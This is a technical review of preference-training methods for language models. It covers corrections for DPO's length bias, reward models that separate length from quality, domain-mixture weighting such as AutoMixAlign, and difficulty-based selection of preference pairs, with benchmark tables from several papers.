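*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* introduced SamPO, a correction that compares equal numbers of tokens. The paper argues that the sum over tokens causes verbosity because it overestimates the reward for pairs with a long chosen response, which then contribute more to training. But in the paper's own gradient formula, a larger margin lowers a pair's weight. In the example, the weight is 0.40 if the long answer is chosen and 0.60 if the short one is. The update does change the probabilities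 of more tokens in a longer response, but in balanced data long responses are rejected as often as they are chosen. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) makes the narrower claim that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen responses are systematically longer.

The SamPO experiments show that the loss matters when the data stays the same. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the shorter response always won. Its average score on five benchmarks was 40.6% with DPO and 49.7% with SamPO. On an instruction-following test, it scored 6.0% with DPO and 33.9% with SamPO. When the longer response always won, the averages were almost the same, 51.0% with DPO and 50.8% with SamPO. These datasets are as unbalanced as possible, so the experiment doesn't measure how much length preference DPO acquires from balanced data.

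### Averaging and sampling tokens

Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains that this removes the advantage long responses gain from summing log-ratios over tokens.

Averaging log-ratios over tokens treats quality as a property of the typical token. Suppose a 100-token answer has a mean log-ratio of 0.06 per token, and its author adds 200 tokens of necessary background with a log-ratio of zero. The sum stays at 6, but the mean falls to 0.02, so averaging penalizes the answer for including text the reader needs. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalization to its own method significantly lowered scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It attributes the drop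 to training for the average reward per token instead of the total.

SimPO, a method from 2024, also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model and adds a target for the reward margin. In the SamPO study, a small model trained with SimPO on Anthropic's dialogue data wrote answers of only 15 tokens on average. Where the preferred response offered to provide links, the model wrote just "Sure!" On summaries of Reddit posts, it won only 33% of comparisons with the starting model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 31.3%, compared with 23.2% for DPO. Because SimPO makes all three changes, these results don't isolate the effect of averaging.

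Later methods average log-probabilities over tokens but keep the reference model. Olmo 3's developers used such a loss, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines one with a margin that depends on the strength of the preference.

SamPO randomly samples tokens from the longer response to match the length of the shorter one, then adds up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. In the example, it would compare 100 tokens from each answer, and both would have a reward of 0.2. On average, this is the same as multiplying each response's mean log-ratio by the length of the shorter response. SamPO therefore shares the assumption behind averaging and adds random variation. If a single token makes a 300-token answer wrong, a sample of 100 tokens misses it two-thirds of the time.

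The SamPO researchers preferred sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens. Their results with the 13-billion-parameter model support this choice.

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 |
| Averaged, with rescaling | 14.5% | 283 |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SamPO also raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 23.2% to 32.0% and cut the average answer from 422 to 375 tokens. In a human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model, annotators found 78.2% of answers acceptable with SamPO, compared with 72.0% with DPO. But on the Reddit summaries, SamPO increased the average length from 54 to 70 tokens.

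*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites the likelihood to separate verbosity from content, and reports outputs 10 to 40% shorter.

### Adding a length term to the loss

R-DPO, the method proposed in *Disentangling Length from Quality*, keeps the sum and adds a term for the difference in length:

loss = −log σ(u + α × [length of chosen − length of rejected])

Here u is DPO's usual reward margin, and α sets the strength of the length correction, which applies only during training. If α is 0.005 and the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, the correction adds 1.0 to the margin, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. If the chosen response is 200 tokens shorter, the correction subtracts 1.0, and the policy has more to learn.

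This assumes that every extra token is worth the same to annotators and that the developer knows how much. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) replaces the fixed value with a learned one. Its loss adds a bias θ to the margin if only the chosen response counts as long, subtracts θ if only the rejected one does, and otherwise leaves the margin unchanged. Training fits θ together with the policy, either as one value for all annotators or as a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator.

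A test of the method on MultiPref counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In pairs where one response was long, its log-odds of winning were 0.99. The learned θ was lower, between 0.69 and 0.81, because the policy accounted for some of those wins.

The labels cannot determine the right value of θ. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same labels fit equally well whether long answers deserve a higher reward or all annotators share a bias towards them. In their experiments, training starts with θ at zero and the policy equal to the reference model, and most of the shared preference ends up in θ. Answers then stay closer to the reference model's length, even if people have good reasons to want longer ones. The researchers describe the choice as normative.

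To check whether the policy still relies on length, they computed a gap, which is the accuracy of its implicit reward on held-out pairs with a clear difference in length minus its accuracy on the other pairs. The table gives results for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. BA-DPO here uses a single θ for all annotators, and R-DPO uses an α of 0.005.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
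|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening caused by DPO. R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of it, but its gap turned negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a preference for shorter responses. At the published α of 0.02, a difference of 200 tokens shifts the margin by 4.0, about four times the log-odds in the labels. R-DPO's answers collapsed to 138 tokens at this setting, and 70% of them contained Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO.

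SamPO reduced the gap even though its answers were longer than DPO's, so the implicit reward's preference for length can weaken while outputs get longer. The gap is also an imperfect measure, because a policy that ignores length would still have a positive gap if responses that differ in length also differ more in quality.

Shorter outputs don't prove that R-DPO removed the model's length preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that in 11 of the 12 penalized settings from the original R-DPO experiments, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

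### Separating length from quality in a reward model

An ordinary reward model produces one score for the whole response, so DPO's sum over tokens does not affect it. It can still learn a length preference from the labels, and two methods are designed to remove that preference during training.

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs that share internal features, and trains one to correlate with length and the other not to. It discards the length output before reinforcement learning and uses the other as the reward.

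ODIN measures dependence on length with a linear correlation, which can miss a curved relation. If the score rises up to 100 tokens and then falls by the same amount, the linear correlation could be zero even though the model scores answers of about 100 tokens highest. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, addresses this with the FiMi-RM method.

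FiMi-RM first trains an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias. A small network then fits a curve that predicts the reward from length alone. The reward model continues training on the preference pairs, with an added loss that lowers the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve can adapt as the reward model changes.

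The researchers compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, with ODIN, and with a length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per token. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the labels when the chosen response was longer than the rejected one and when it was shorter.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, chosen longer | Qwen2.5-7B, chosen shorter | Gemma2-9B, chosen longer | Gemma2-9B, chosen shorter |
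|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM reduced the difference between the two groups from 24 to 8 points with Qwen and from 33 to 3 points with Gemma. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point with either model.

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's, which gave these length-controlled win rates.

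| Reward model | Qwen, best of 8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best of 8 | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 58.6% | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 58.9% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in all four tests, but it led ODIN by only 1.2 to 3.3 points, and the results have no confidence intervals. DPO with FiMi-RM also produced answers about 30% shorter than DPO with the ordinary reward model (174 tokens instead of 254 with Qwen, and 189 instead of 267 with Gemma).

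Both methods aim for a score that is unrelated to length. This overcorrects if longer answers tend to be better, as does discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often. Another correction, which needs no retraining, fits a local regression of score on length and subtracts the estimated effect of length from the score. It has the same weakness because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, it assumes that the true reward is independent of length.

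### Corrections to the loss and balanced data

DPO sums log-ratios over a response's tokens, and balancing the labels by length does not change this. Averaging the log-ratios instead does not correct a length bias in the labels. If the longer response wins 60% of pairs only because it is longer, a policy trained on mean log-ratios can still learn to favour long responses. R-DPO, BA-DPO, ODIN and FiMi-RM counteract the same imbalance as balancing does, but they keep all the pairs. None of these methods can determine from the labels alone how much of a longer answer's success is due to its quality rather than its length.

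Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, compared data augmentation with ODIN, using the same 3-billion-parameter base model. They trained reward models on about 412,000 added pairs, some with responses rewritten to a similar length and others with degraded content at the same length. After PPO, their best policy had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, against 12.2% for the ODIN policy and 17.0% for the starting model. Both trained policies wrote answers about half as long as the starting model's.

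This is weak evidence that changing the data works better. Kim and colleagues reimplemented ODIN on a smaller model, and their version may not have worked well. Its policy did worse than the model it started from, whereas in the RRM experiments ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points over an ordinary reward model. The reward models were also barely distinguishable on RewardBench, where ODIN scored 49.6% and the best augmented model 50.6%, both about as good as guessing.

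Liu et al. and Cai et al. also found that their augmented data beat ODIN, by smaller margins. In all three studies, researchers tested their own data method against someone else's correction. The FiMi-RM experiments include no data method. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that R-DPO and a length penalty shortened answers only slightly during repeated rounds of DPO. The paper's own method, which is meant to prevent bias from building up between rounds, shortened them more.

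Other projects combined both approaches. Zhang and colleagues used length-balanced sampling with a length penalty, but tested only the penalty separately. Olmo 3's developers capped length differences and used length-normalized DPO. None of these studies trained DPO on length-balanced pairs both with and without averaging, so it remains unknown how much of DPO's verbosity comes from the sum.

Correcting the same imbalance twice can also overshoot. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers 60% of the time only because of their length, and a developer removes this length bonus of 0.41 by discarding pairs until the split is even. If the developer then trains on the remaining pairs using R-DPO with an α of 0.005, and the responses differ by 200 tokens, the policy must learn a length penalty of 1.0 to reproduce the even split.

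## Setting the share of each domain

A model cannot learn a bonus for a domain itself, but the domain's share of the training data determines how much its pairs influence the model. If a domain supplies only 3% of the pairs, the model can perform poorly on it while barely raising its average loss. Developers try to prevent this by fixing the shares in advance or adjusting them during training.

### Four rules for the shares

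All the rules minimise a weighted sum of losses:

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Here L is the average loss on the pairs of one domain, w is that domain's share, and k is the number of domains. The shares sum to 1. The rules differ in how they set w.

Pooling the data as collected gives domain i the share wᵢ = nᵢ/N, where nᵢ is its number of pairs and N is the total. Training on the pooled data minimises the average loss per pair. This is suitable when the dataset has the same mix of domains as the requests the model will later receive, and mistakes matter equally in every domain. Preference datasets seldom meet both conditions.

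Equal sampling sets wᵢ = 1/k, so training minimises the unweighted average of the domain losses. Each subject's share therefore depends on how the developer divides the data into domains. Code gets a third of the weight if the domains are chat, mathematics and code, but half if the developer splits code into Python and other languages.

Quotas set each wᵢ to a value that the developer chooses, such as the domain's expected share of future use. A cap of c pairs only trims the large domains:

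wᵢ = min(nᵢ, c) / [min(n₁, c) + … + min(nₖ, c)]

Adaptive rules change the shares during training according to how well the model is doing in each domain. The simplest rules minimise the largest domain loss rather than an average, so very good results in chat cannot make up for bad results in mathematics.

The table applies pooling and the three kinds of fixed rule to the earlier example of 2,800 chat pairs, 100 mathematics pairs and 100 code pairs.

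| Rule | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Uses of each mathematics pair per use of a chat pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1 |
| Cap of 500 pairs | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1 (after discarding 2,300 chat pairs) |
| Quotas of 50%, 25% and 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 14 |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 28 |

Raising a small domain's share without collecting more data gives that domain more influence on the model, but only by repeating the same pairs more often, as the last column shows. With equal sampling, the model sees each mathematics pair 28 times as often as each chat pair, and may memorise the 100 mathematics pairs instead of learning what they have in common.

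### How AutoMixAlign adjusts the shares

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, propose an adaptive rule for DPO. They first train a specialist for each domain by running DPO on a copy of the starting model with only that domain's pairs. The specialist's loss on a pair becomes the target for that pair, because it indicates how low the loss can go when the model trains on that domain alone. The targets do not change, so the researchers compute them once and store them with the data.

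They then train a generalist on all the domains. For each pair, they calculate how far it still is from the specialist:

excess loss = max(generalist's loss − specialist's loss, 0)

Subtracting the specialist's loss keeps the method from favouring domains where the loss is high but can hardly be reduced. Suppose chat labels are noisy, so that even the chat specialist has a loss of 0.60, while the code specialist reaches 0.20. If the generalist's losses are 0.62 on chat and 0.45 on code, a rule based on the loss alone would favour chat, where there is almost nothing left to learn. The excess losses are 0.02 on chat and 0.25 on code, so a rule based on them correctly favours code.

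The maximum in the formula clips the excess loss at zero, so a pair stops contributing once the generalist does as well on it as the specialist. Clipping applies to each pair separately, before averaging. If the generalist's loss is 0.2 higher than the specialist's on one pair and 0.2 lower on another, the plain average is zero, but the clipped average is 0.1. Training then continues only on the pair where the generalist is worse.

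The full objective is a minimax problem:

minimise over the generalist: the largest, over all domains, of the average clipped excess loss

Always training on the worst domain alone would make the shares jump back and forth. AutoMixAlign changes them gradually. It gives each domain a weight q, starting at 1/k, and after every batch multiplies it by the exponential of the domain's average excess loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and mixes in a small equal share for every domain:

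wᵢ = 0.9qᵢ + 0.1/k

If two domains start with equal weights and have average excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, one step of this rule moves the shares to 54% and 46%. Ten steps with the same losses would move them to 84% and 16%. As the generalist improves in the neglected domain, its excess loss there falls and the shift slows. The equal part keeps any domain from disappearing, and with two domains, each keeps at least 5%.

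The method has two versions. The reweighting version draws about the same number of pairs from every domain and multiplies each domain's loss by its share. The resampling version draws pairs in proportion to the shares and counts each pair equally. When it updates the weights, it also divides each domain's average excess loss by q to compensate for drawing from some domains less often.

Reweighting wastes computation when the shares are very unequal, because the model still processes pairs whose weight is close to zero. Corrado and colleagues showed this with an artificial mixture of 11 tasks. One task had 10,000 safety pairs, and each of the other ten was a copy of the same 250 coding pairs. Reweighting drew one pair in 11 from the safety data, or about 1,136 in a full pass. The model trained this way gave non-toxic answers at most 90% of the time. Resampling soon raised the safety share,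 and the model trained with it came close to 100%.

The researchers also prove that, for convex losses, the largest loss on any domain approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. A language model's loss is not convex, so the proof does not cover it, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### When adaptive shares helped

Corrado and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with DPO on each of three combinations of datasets. They measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval 2 and an instruction-following test, and coding on two sets of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. They measured harmlessness as the share of non-toxic answers on the Toxigen benchmark. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a column because the columns average different benchmarks.

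| Training method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| Adaptive resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |

In the test of helpfulness and coding, both fixed rules left the model slightly worse on average than before training. Pooling the data lowered the MBPP score from 49.90 to 37.77, and equal sampling lowered it to 36.33, while both adaptive methods raised it to just over 51. Having too few coding pairs cannot fully explain these drops, because the specialist trained only on chat data still scored 44.60. Both fixed mixtures led to lower MBPP scores than training on either chat or coding data alone.

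In the test of helpfulness and harmlessness, equal sampling, which gives each domain half of the data, came within 0.6 points of the adaptive methods. All the mixed models gave non-toxic answers more than 99% of the time, so the differences come almost entirely from helpfulness. Helpfulness, measured by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, depended heavily on the shares. The win rate was 6.90% with pooled data, below the starting model's 8.64%, but 15.51% with equal sampling and 16.21% and 16.88% with the two adaptive methods.

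With all three domains, equal sampling was the worst way of combining the data. Its MBPP score fell to 27.70, while pooled data kept the score at 50.00. Equal sampling beat pooling by 0.3 and 3.8 points in the two-domain tests but lost by 6.0 points in the three-domain test. An adaptive method helps most when the developer would otherwise have picked the wrong fixed rule, and there is no simple way to tell from these results which rule that will be. The size of the method's benefit also depends on which fixed rule it is compared with. In the three-domain test, adaptive reweighting scored 9.42 points higher than equal sampling, which is the paper's headline improvement, and 3.43 points higher than pooled data.

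AutoMixAlign changes both the domain shares and the loss. A further experiment on the three domains separates their effects. These are the average scores for the resampling version.

| Loss | Equal shares | Adaptive shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.96 | 51.42 |
| Clipped | 52.05 | 53.18 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement. Clipping the loss while keeping the shares equal raised the average by 7.1 points, and letting the shares adapt as well added only 1.1. Much of the damage from equal sampling therefore seems to come from training too long on some pairs. Corrado and colleagues observed this directly in the version without clipping, whose loss on the coding pairs fell below the specialist's within the first half of a pass through the data, before they had saved any checkpoint. That version also scored lower on MBPP than the starting model. The same overfitting might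 explain why the mixtures in the first test did worse than their component datasets.

The researchers also fixed each domain's share at its average from an adaptive run. With resampling, the average score was 50.70, lower than with equal shares. With reweighting, it was 54.09, almost as high as the full method's 54.38. This contradiction may only be noise, because they evaluated a single model for each method and combination. When the shares stay equal, the two versions are almost the same procedure, yet they averaged 52.05 and 52.61, with win rates of 13.90% and 9.69% on AlpacaEval 2. A lead of about one point in the average score is therefore weak evidence, and a gap of about four points on a single benchmark can arise with almost no difference in method.

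Training the specialists doubles the number of updates, however many domains there are, because together they process as much data as the generalist. This takes more compute than one run on pooled data but less than a search over many mixtures. Averaging the specialists' parameters requires no generalist. In the test of helpfulness and coding, an average with three quarters of the weight on the chat specialist scored 40.43, slightly more than adaptive resampling, although it lowered the MBPP score.

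### Why equal numbers of prompts do not give equal influence

Even if every domain has the same number of prompts, one can dominate training when its outputs are longer and the loss averages over tokens. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *RM-OPD* with generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. They trained separate specialist models for mathematics, code and safety. A single student model then wrote judgements, and each token's training signal came from comparing the student's probability for that token with the probability from the relevant domain's specialist. The loss averaged these signals over all tokens in the batch.

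The researchers drew equal numbers of prompts from the three domains, but mathematics accounted for 63.28% of the tokens, code for 21.96% and safety for 14.76%. The average mathematics judgement was therefore more than four times as long as the average safety judgement. As a result, mathematics had almost twice its intended influence, and safety had less than half of its intended influence.

Their correction, domain contribution reweighting, multiplies the signal from every token by

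weight = target share of the domain / observed token share of the domain

Suppose a batch has equal numbers of outputs from two domains, with 200 tokens per output in one domain and 800 in the other. The token shares are 20% and 80%. For a target of 50% each, the weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the short outputs and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the long ones. Every output then counts as 500 tokens (200 × 2.5 or 800 × 0.625). At the token shares in the experiment, the weights would be 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

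Su and colleagues tested the correction by training the student with and without it. The table shows the average accuracy on four benchmarks per domain.

| Domain | With reweighting | Without reweighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86.02% | 86.11% | −0.09 |
| Code | 73.85% | 70.42% | +3.43 |
| Safety | 78.60% | 76.13% | +2.48 |
| All | 79.49% | 77.55% | +1.94 |

When the influence of mathematics fell from 63% towards a third, performance improved in the domains with short judgements and barely fell in mathematics. This suggests that mathematics had more weight than it needed.

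The gain in code is based on little data, though. On JudgeBench, accuracy was 9.59 points higher with reweighting, but this benchmark has only 73 coding comparisons, so the difference is seven comparisons. Without JudgeBench, the average gain in code is 1.4 points, and the two models were level on the largest code benchmark, which has 8,866 comparisons. The result for safety is more consistent, since accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

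The correction was probably also incomplete, because Su and colleagues calculated the weights within micro-batches, the small groups of outputs that fit into memory together. The student's judgements averaged about 4,400 tokens in evaluation, so a micro-batch can hold only a few of them. If all of these are about mathematics, the observed share and the target are both 100%, so the weight is 1 and mathematics keeps its length advantage in that micro-batch. Calculating the weights over the whole batch would avoid this.

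Ordinary reward models do not have quite the same problem. The Bradley-Terry loss yields one number per pair, so a long response doesn't count as several examples. DPO also has one loss per pair, but its gradient sums contributions from every token, so a domain with long answers may move the policy further per pair. Dividing the log-ratios by length, as Olmo 3's developers did, reduces this effect. Without that division, the number of pairs is only a rough measure of each domain's influence in DPO.

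Even correctly measured influence doesn't determine how well the model does in a domain, because training on one domain also changes the others. Su and colleagues describe this with an approximation for one small training step:

change in Lₑ ≈ −η × [wₑ‖gₑ‖² + the sum over other domains d of w_d⟨gₑ, g_d⟩]

Here Lₑ is the loss in domain e, g is the gradient of a domain's loss, and η is the learning rate. The first term is the progress domain e makes from its own data. The products in the second term are positive if two domains' gradients point in similar directions and negative if they conflict. Raising the share of mathematics therefore helps safety if the product of their gradients is positive and harms it if the product is negative.

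The researchers also trained models with conventional reinforcement learning, adding one domain at a time, and saw both effects. The table gives accuracy on the three parts of RewardBench.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.89% | 86.58% | 86.79% |
| Mathematics | 68.92% | 96.42% | 91.57% |
| Mathematics and code | 67.97% | 93.96% | 93.39% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.16% | 92.62% | 93.80% |

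Mathematics data raised accuracy on code by almost five points but lowered accuracy on safety by three. Adding code data then lowered accuracy on mathematics by about 2.5 points. Adding safety data lowered it by another 1.3, while accuracy on code still rose slightly. Accuracy on safety rose above its starting level only once the mixture included safety data.

With conventional reinforcement learning, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 83.87% when mathematics was the only training domain. It rose to 84.71% when the researchers added code, then fell to 81.76% when they also added safety. The student trained by the specialists lost less when safety was added, falling from 86.99% to 86.02%. How much accuracy a model loses by sharing its training between domains therefore depends on the training method as well as on each domain's share.

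### How developers choose shares in practice

Most documented mixtures are set by a combination of measurement and judgement. Olmo 3's developers ran mixing experiments to choose their preference data, and for reinforcement learning they gave the domains roughly equal shares. They also capped repeated role-play characters at 10. This cap controls the mix within a domain, because a set of chat prompts can have the right share overall and still draw much of its content from a few users who return to the same fictional character.

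Filtering on other attributes can also change the domain shares. Olmo 3's limit on length differences applied only to chat and multi-turn pairs, so it also reduced the share of chat unless the developers replaced the pairs it removed.

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an economical way to test data sources. LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese and English models, and its developers used the method for mid-training, an intermediate stage in which a model learns from ordinary text and worked answers before supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The method would work equally well for sources of preference pairs.

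The developers had eight candidate sources to add to a fixed base. Testing every combination would have taken 2⁸ = 256 training runs, so they used a fractional factorial design with 16. In such a design, each source is present in half of the runs, and the other sources are spread evenly over the runs with and without it. The difference between the average results of these two groups estimates the source's own effect, and every run contributes to the estimate for every source.

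They dropped one source, a collection of programs translated between programming languages, because it had lowered scores on two coding benchmarks and on English conversation. Synthetic code reviews had by far the largest positive effect on coding. The effect of science and engineering data on one group of tests was strongly positive immediately after mid-training but slightly negative after supervised fine-tuning. With eight sources and ten sets of scores, they estimated 80 effects from only 16 runs, so some of the apparent effects are probably due to chance.

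This design shows whether to include a source at a given weight, but not which weight is best. The developers set the weights by hand, which in effect evened out the sources. The seven sources they kept ranged from 21.9 to 273.6 billion tokens, a factor of 12.5. They gave the smallest a weight of 4 and the largest a weight of 0.5, so the contributions ranged only from 88 to 137 billion tokens.

The developers then varied the learning rate and the overall ratio of new material to earlier pre-training text. Japanese scores were better with more of the new material, while English scores were better with an even split. They chose the even split because the gain in English was larger. That choice depends on how much the developer values each language, which no experiment can determine.

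*When Data Is the Algorithm* is the broadest comparison of preference data. Djuhera and colleagues trained models with DPO on five public datasets under identical settings and then on UltraMix, a selection from all five. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
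| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The dataset devoted to code raised Llama's score on HumanEval from 57.93% to 70.68% but cut its score on a set of science questions from 54.95% to 45.05%. Qwen gained about as much in coding and lost nothing on the science questions, so the harm from giving one domain an extreme share can depend on the model.

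Requests for information make up 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics comes second, at 17% of TuluDPO and 29% of ORPO. Training on TuluDPO nevertheless led to better results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs may matter more than their share. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and ORPO, judging by its full name, has about 40,000, so TuluDPO would have roughly 46,000 mathematics pairs and ORPO 12,000.

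That argument depends on uncertain figures. Elsewhere, the paper gives TuluDPO's share of mathematics as 5.3% instead of 17%, and its share of information requests as 48.6% instead of 38%. At 5.3%, TuluDPO would have about 14,000 mathematics pairs, hardly more than ORPO. ORPO also did better on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, so which dataset seems to teach more mathematics depends on the benchmark.

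The researchers built UltraMix in three steps. They first filtered the data for prompt quality and for agreement between the labels and an independent reward model, which left 170,000 pairs. This version beat TuluDPO on average but did worse on coding and instruction following. They attributed this to the filters having removed many information requests and reasoning tasks. Next, they added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs. Finally, they relaxed the quality filter to add 3,000 information requests and reasoning tasks.

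Both additions raised the average score on all eight models tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The final version also beat TuluDPO on every model, with 30% fewer pairs. Surprisingly, the last step had a visible effect even though it added less than 2% to the data.

It is harder to say that better shares caused these gains, because each step also changed the size of the dataset, and the last one admitted prompts of lower quality. The published shares also do not match the description of the steps. The step from 170,000 to 187,000 pairs was supposed to add only mathematics and coding pairs, but the published shares imply that both domains shrank. Mathematics falls from about 42,200 pairs (24.8%) to 41,300 (22.1%), and coding falls from about 29,400 to 27,100. In the last step, information requests grow by about 11,000 pairs, although the researchers added only 3,000 pairs in total.

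A clean test would vary only the shares and keep the number of pairs and the quality filters constant. Even replacing just the last 3,000 pairs with 3,000 random ones that passed the same filters would show whether the domain of the original pairs mattered.

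## Balancing by difficulty

Developers can also control how many easy and hard pairs a model trains on. Datasets rarely record difficulty, so developers must choose a measure and compute it. Two studies from 2025 define difficulty by almost the same formula but give opposite advice. One drops the hardest half of a dataset, and the other trains on only the hardest tenth.

### Six measures of difficulty

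| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What counts as hard |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step | Train a policy and check a held-out pair after every update | The policy ranks the pair correctly only late in training |
| Held-out loss | Train on other pairs and compute the DPO loss on this one | A high loss |
| Implicit reward gap | Compare a DPO-trained model with its reference model on both responses | A small or negative gap |
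| Outside margin | Have a reward model or a judge such as GPT-4 score both responses | A small difference in score |
| Annotator disagreement | Have several people label the same pair | A split vote |
| Solve rate | Have a model answer a prompt several times and check the answers | Few correct answers |

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the step after which its DPO reward margin stays above 0.4. They measure it only on pairs outside the training data, because otherwise a pair could seem easy just because the model trained on it early.

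Their substitute, held-out loss, takes less compute. It equals −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin under a model trained on other pairs. The implicit reward gap is the same margin m, so a larger gap means a lower loss, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also points out. The two measures can therefore rank the pairs differently only if they come from different models.

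Score margins from an outside judge predict a pair's loss less reliably. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into three levels by held-out loss, then compared the margins at each level, using scores from GPT-4 and from the reward model ArmoRM. Harder pairs, those with higher loss, tended to have smaller margins, but the levels overlapped so much that neither judge's margin predicted a pair's level well.

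The "OK." pair from UltraFeedback, one of the easiest by rating, shows how two measures of difficulty can diverge. With β at 0.01, the value in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a margin of 0.4 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 40. If the reference model gives "OK." a probability of 10%, raising that to 100% adds only 2.3 to the difference. Training must supply the rest by making the eleven-word rejected reply far less likely. Two answers of several hundred tokens could reach the same margin through a small change in each token.

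People and models can also find different pairs hard. One of Gao and colleagues' medium-difficulty examples asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. Annotators with a calculator would agree on the better answer, but a 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to tell which it is. Annotators might also disagree about which of two poems is better when a model confidently prefers one.

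### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues first tested whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They followed 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time, even though the runs used different random subsets of the data.

Checking every pair after every update would take too much compute for a whole dataset, so the researchers used held-out loss instead. They split the data into random halves three times and trained a scoring model on each half, for six in total. Each pair's difficulty was its average loss under the three scoring models that had not trained on it. For each of the four models tested, the correlation between average loss and average learned step was 0.92 or 0.93.

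They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner collection of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They compared pairs in random order, pairs sorted from easy to hard, and a shuffled subset of the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla data). They used ArmoRM to compare the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on the hard UltraFeedback pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The sorted and shuffled easy pairs gave similar results, so most of the benefit came from leaving out hard pairs, not from the order.

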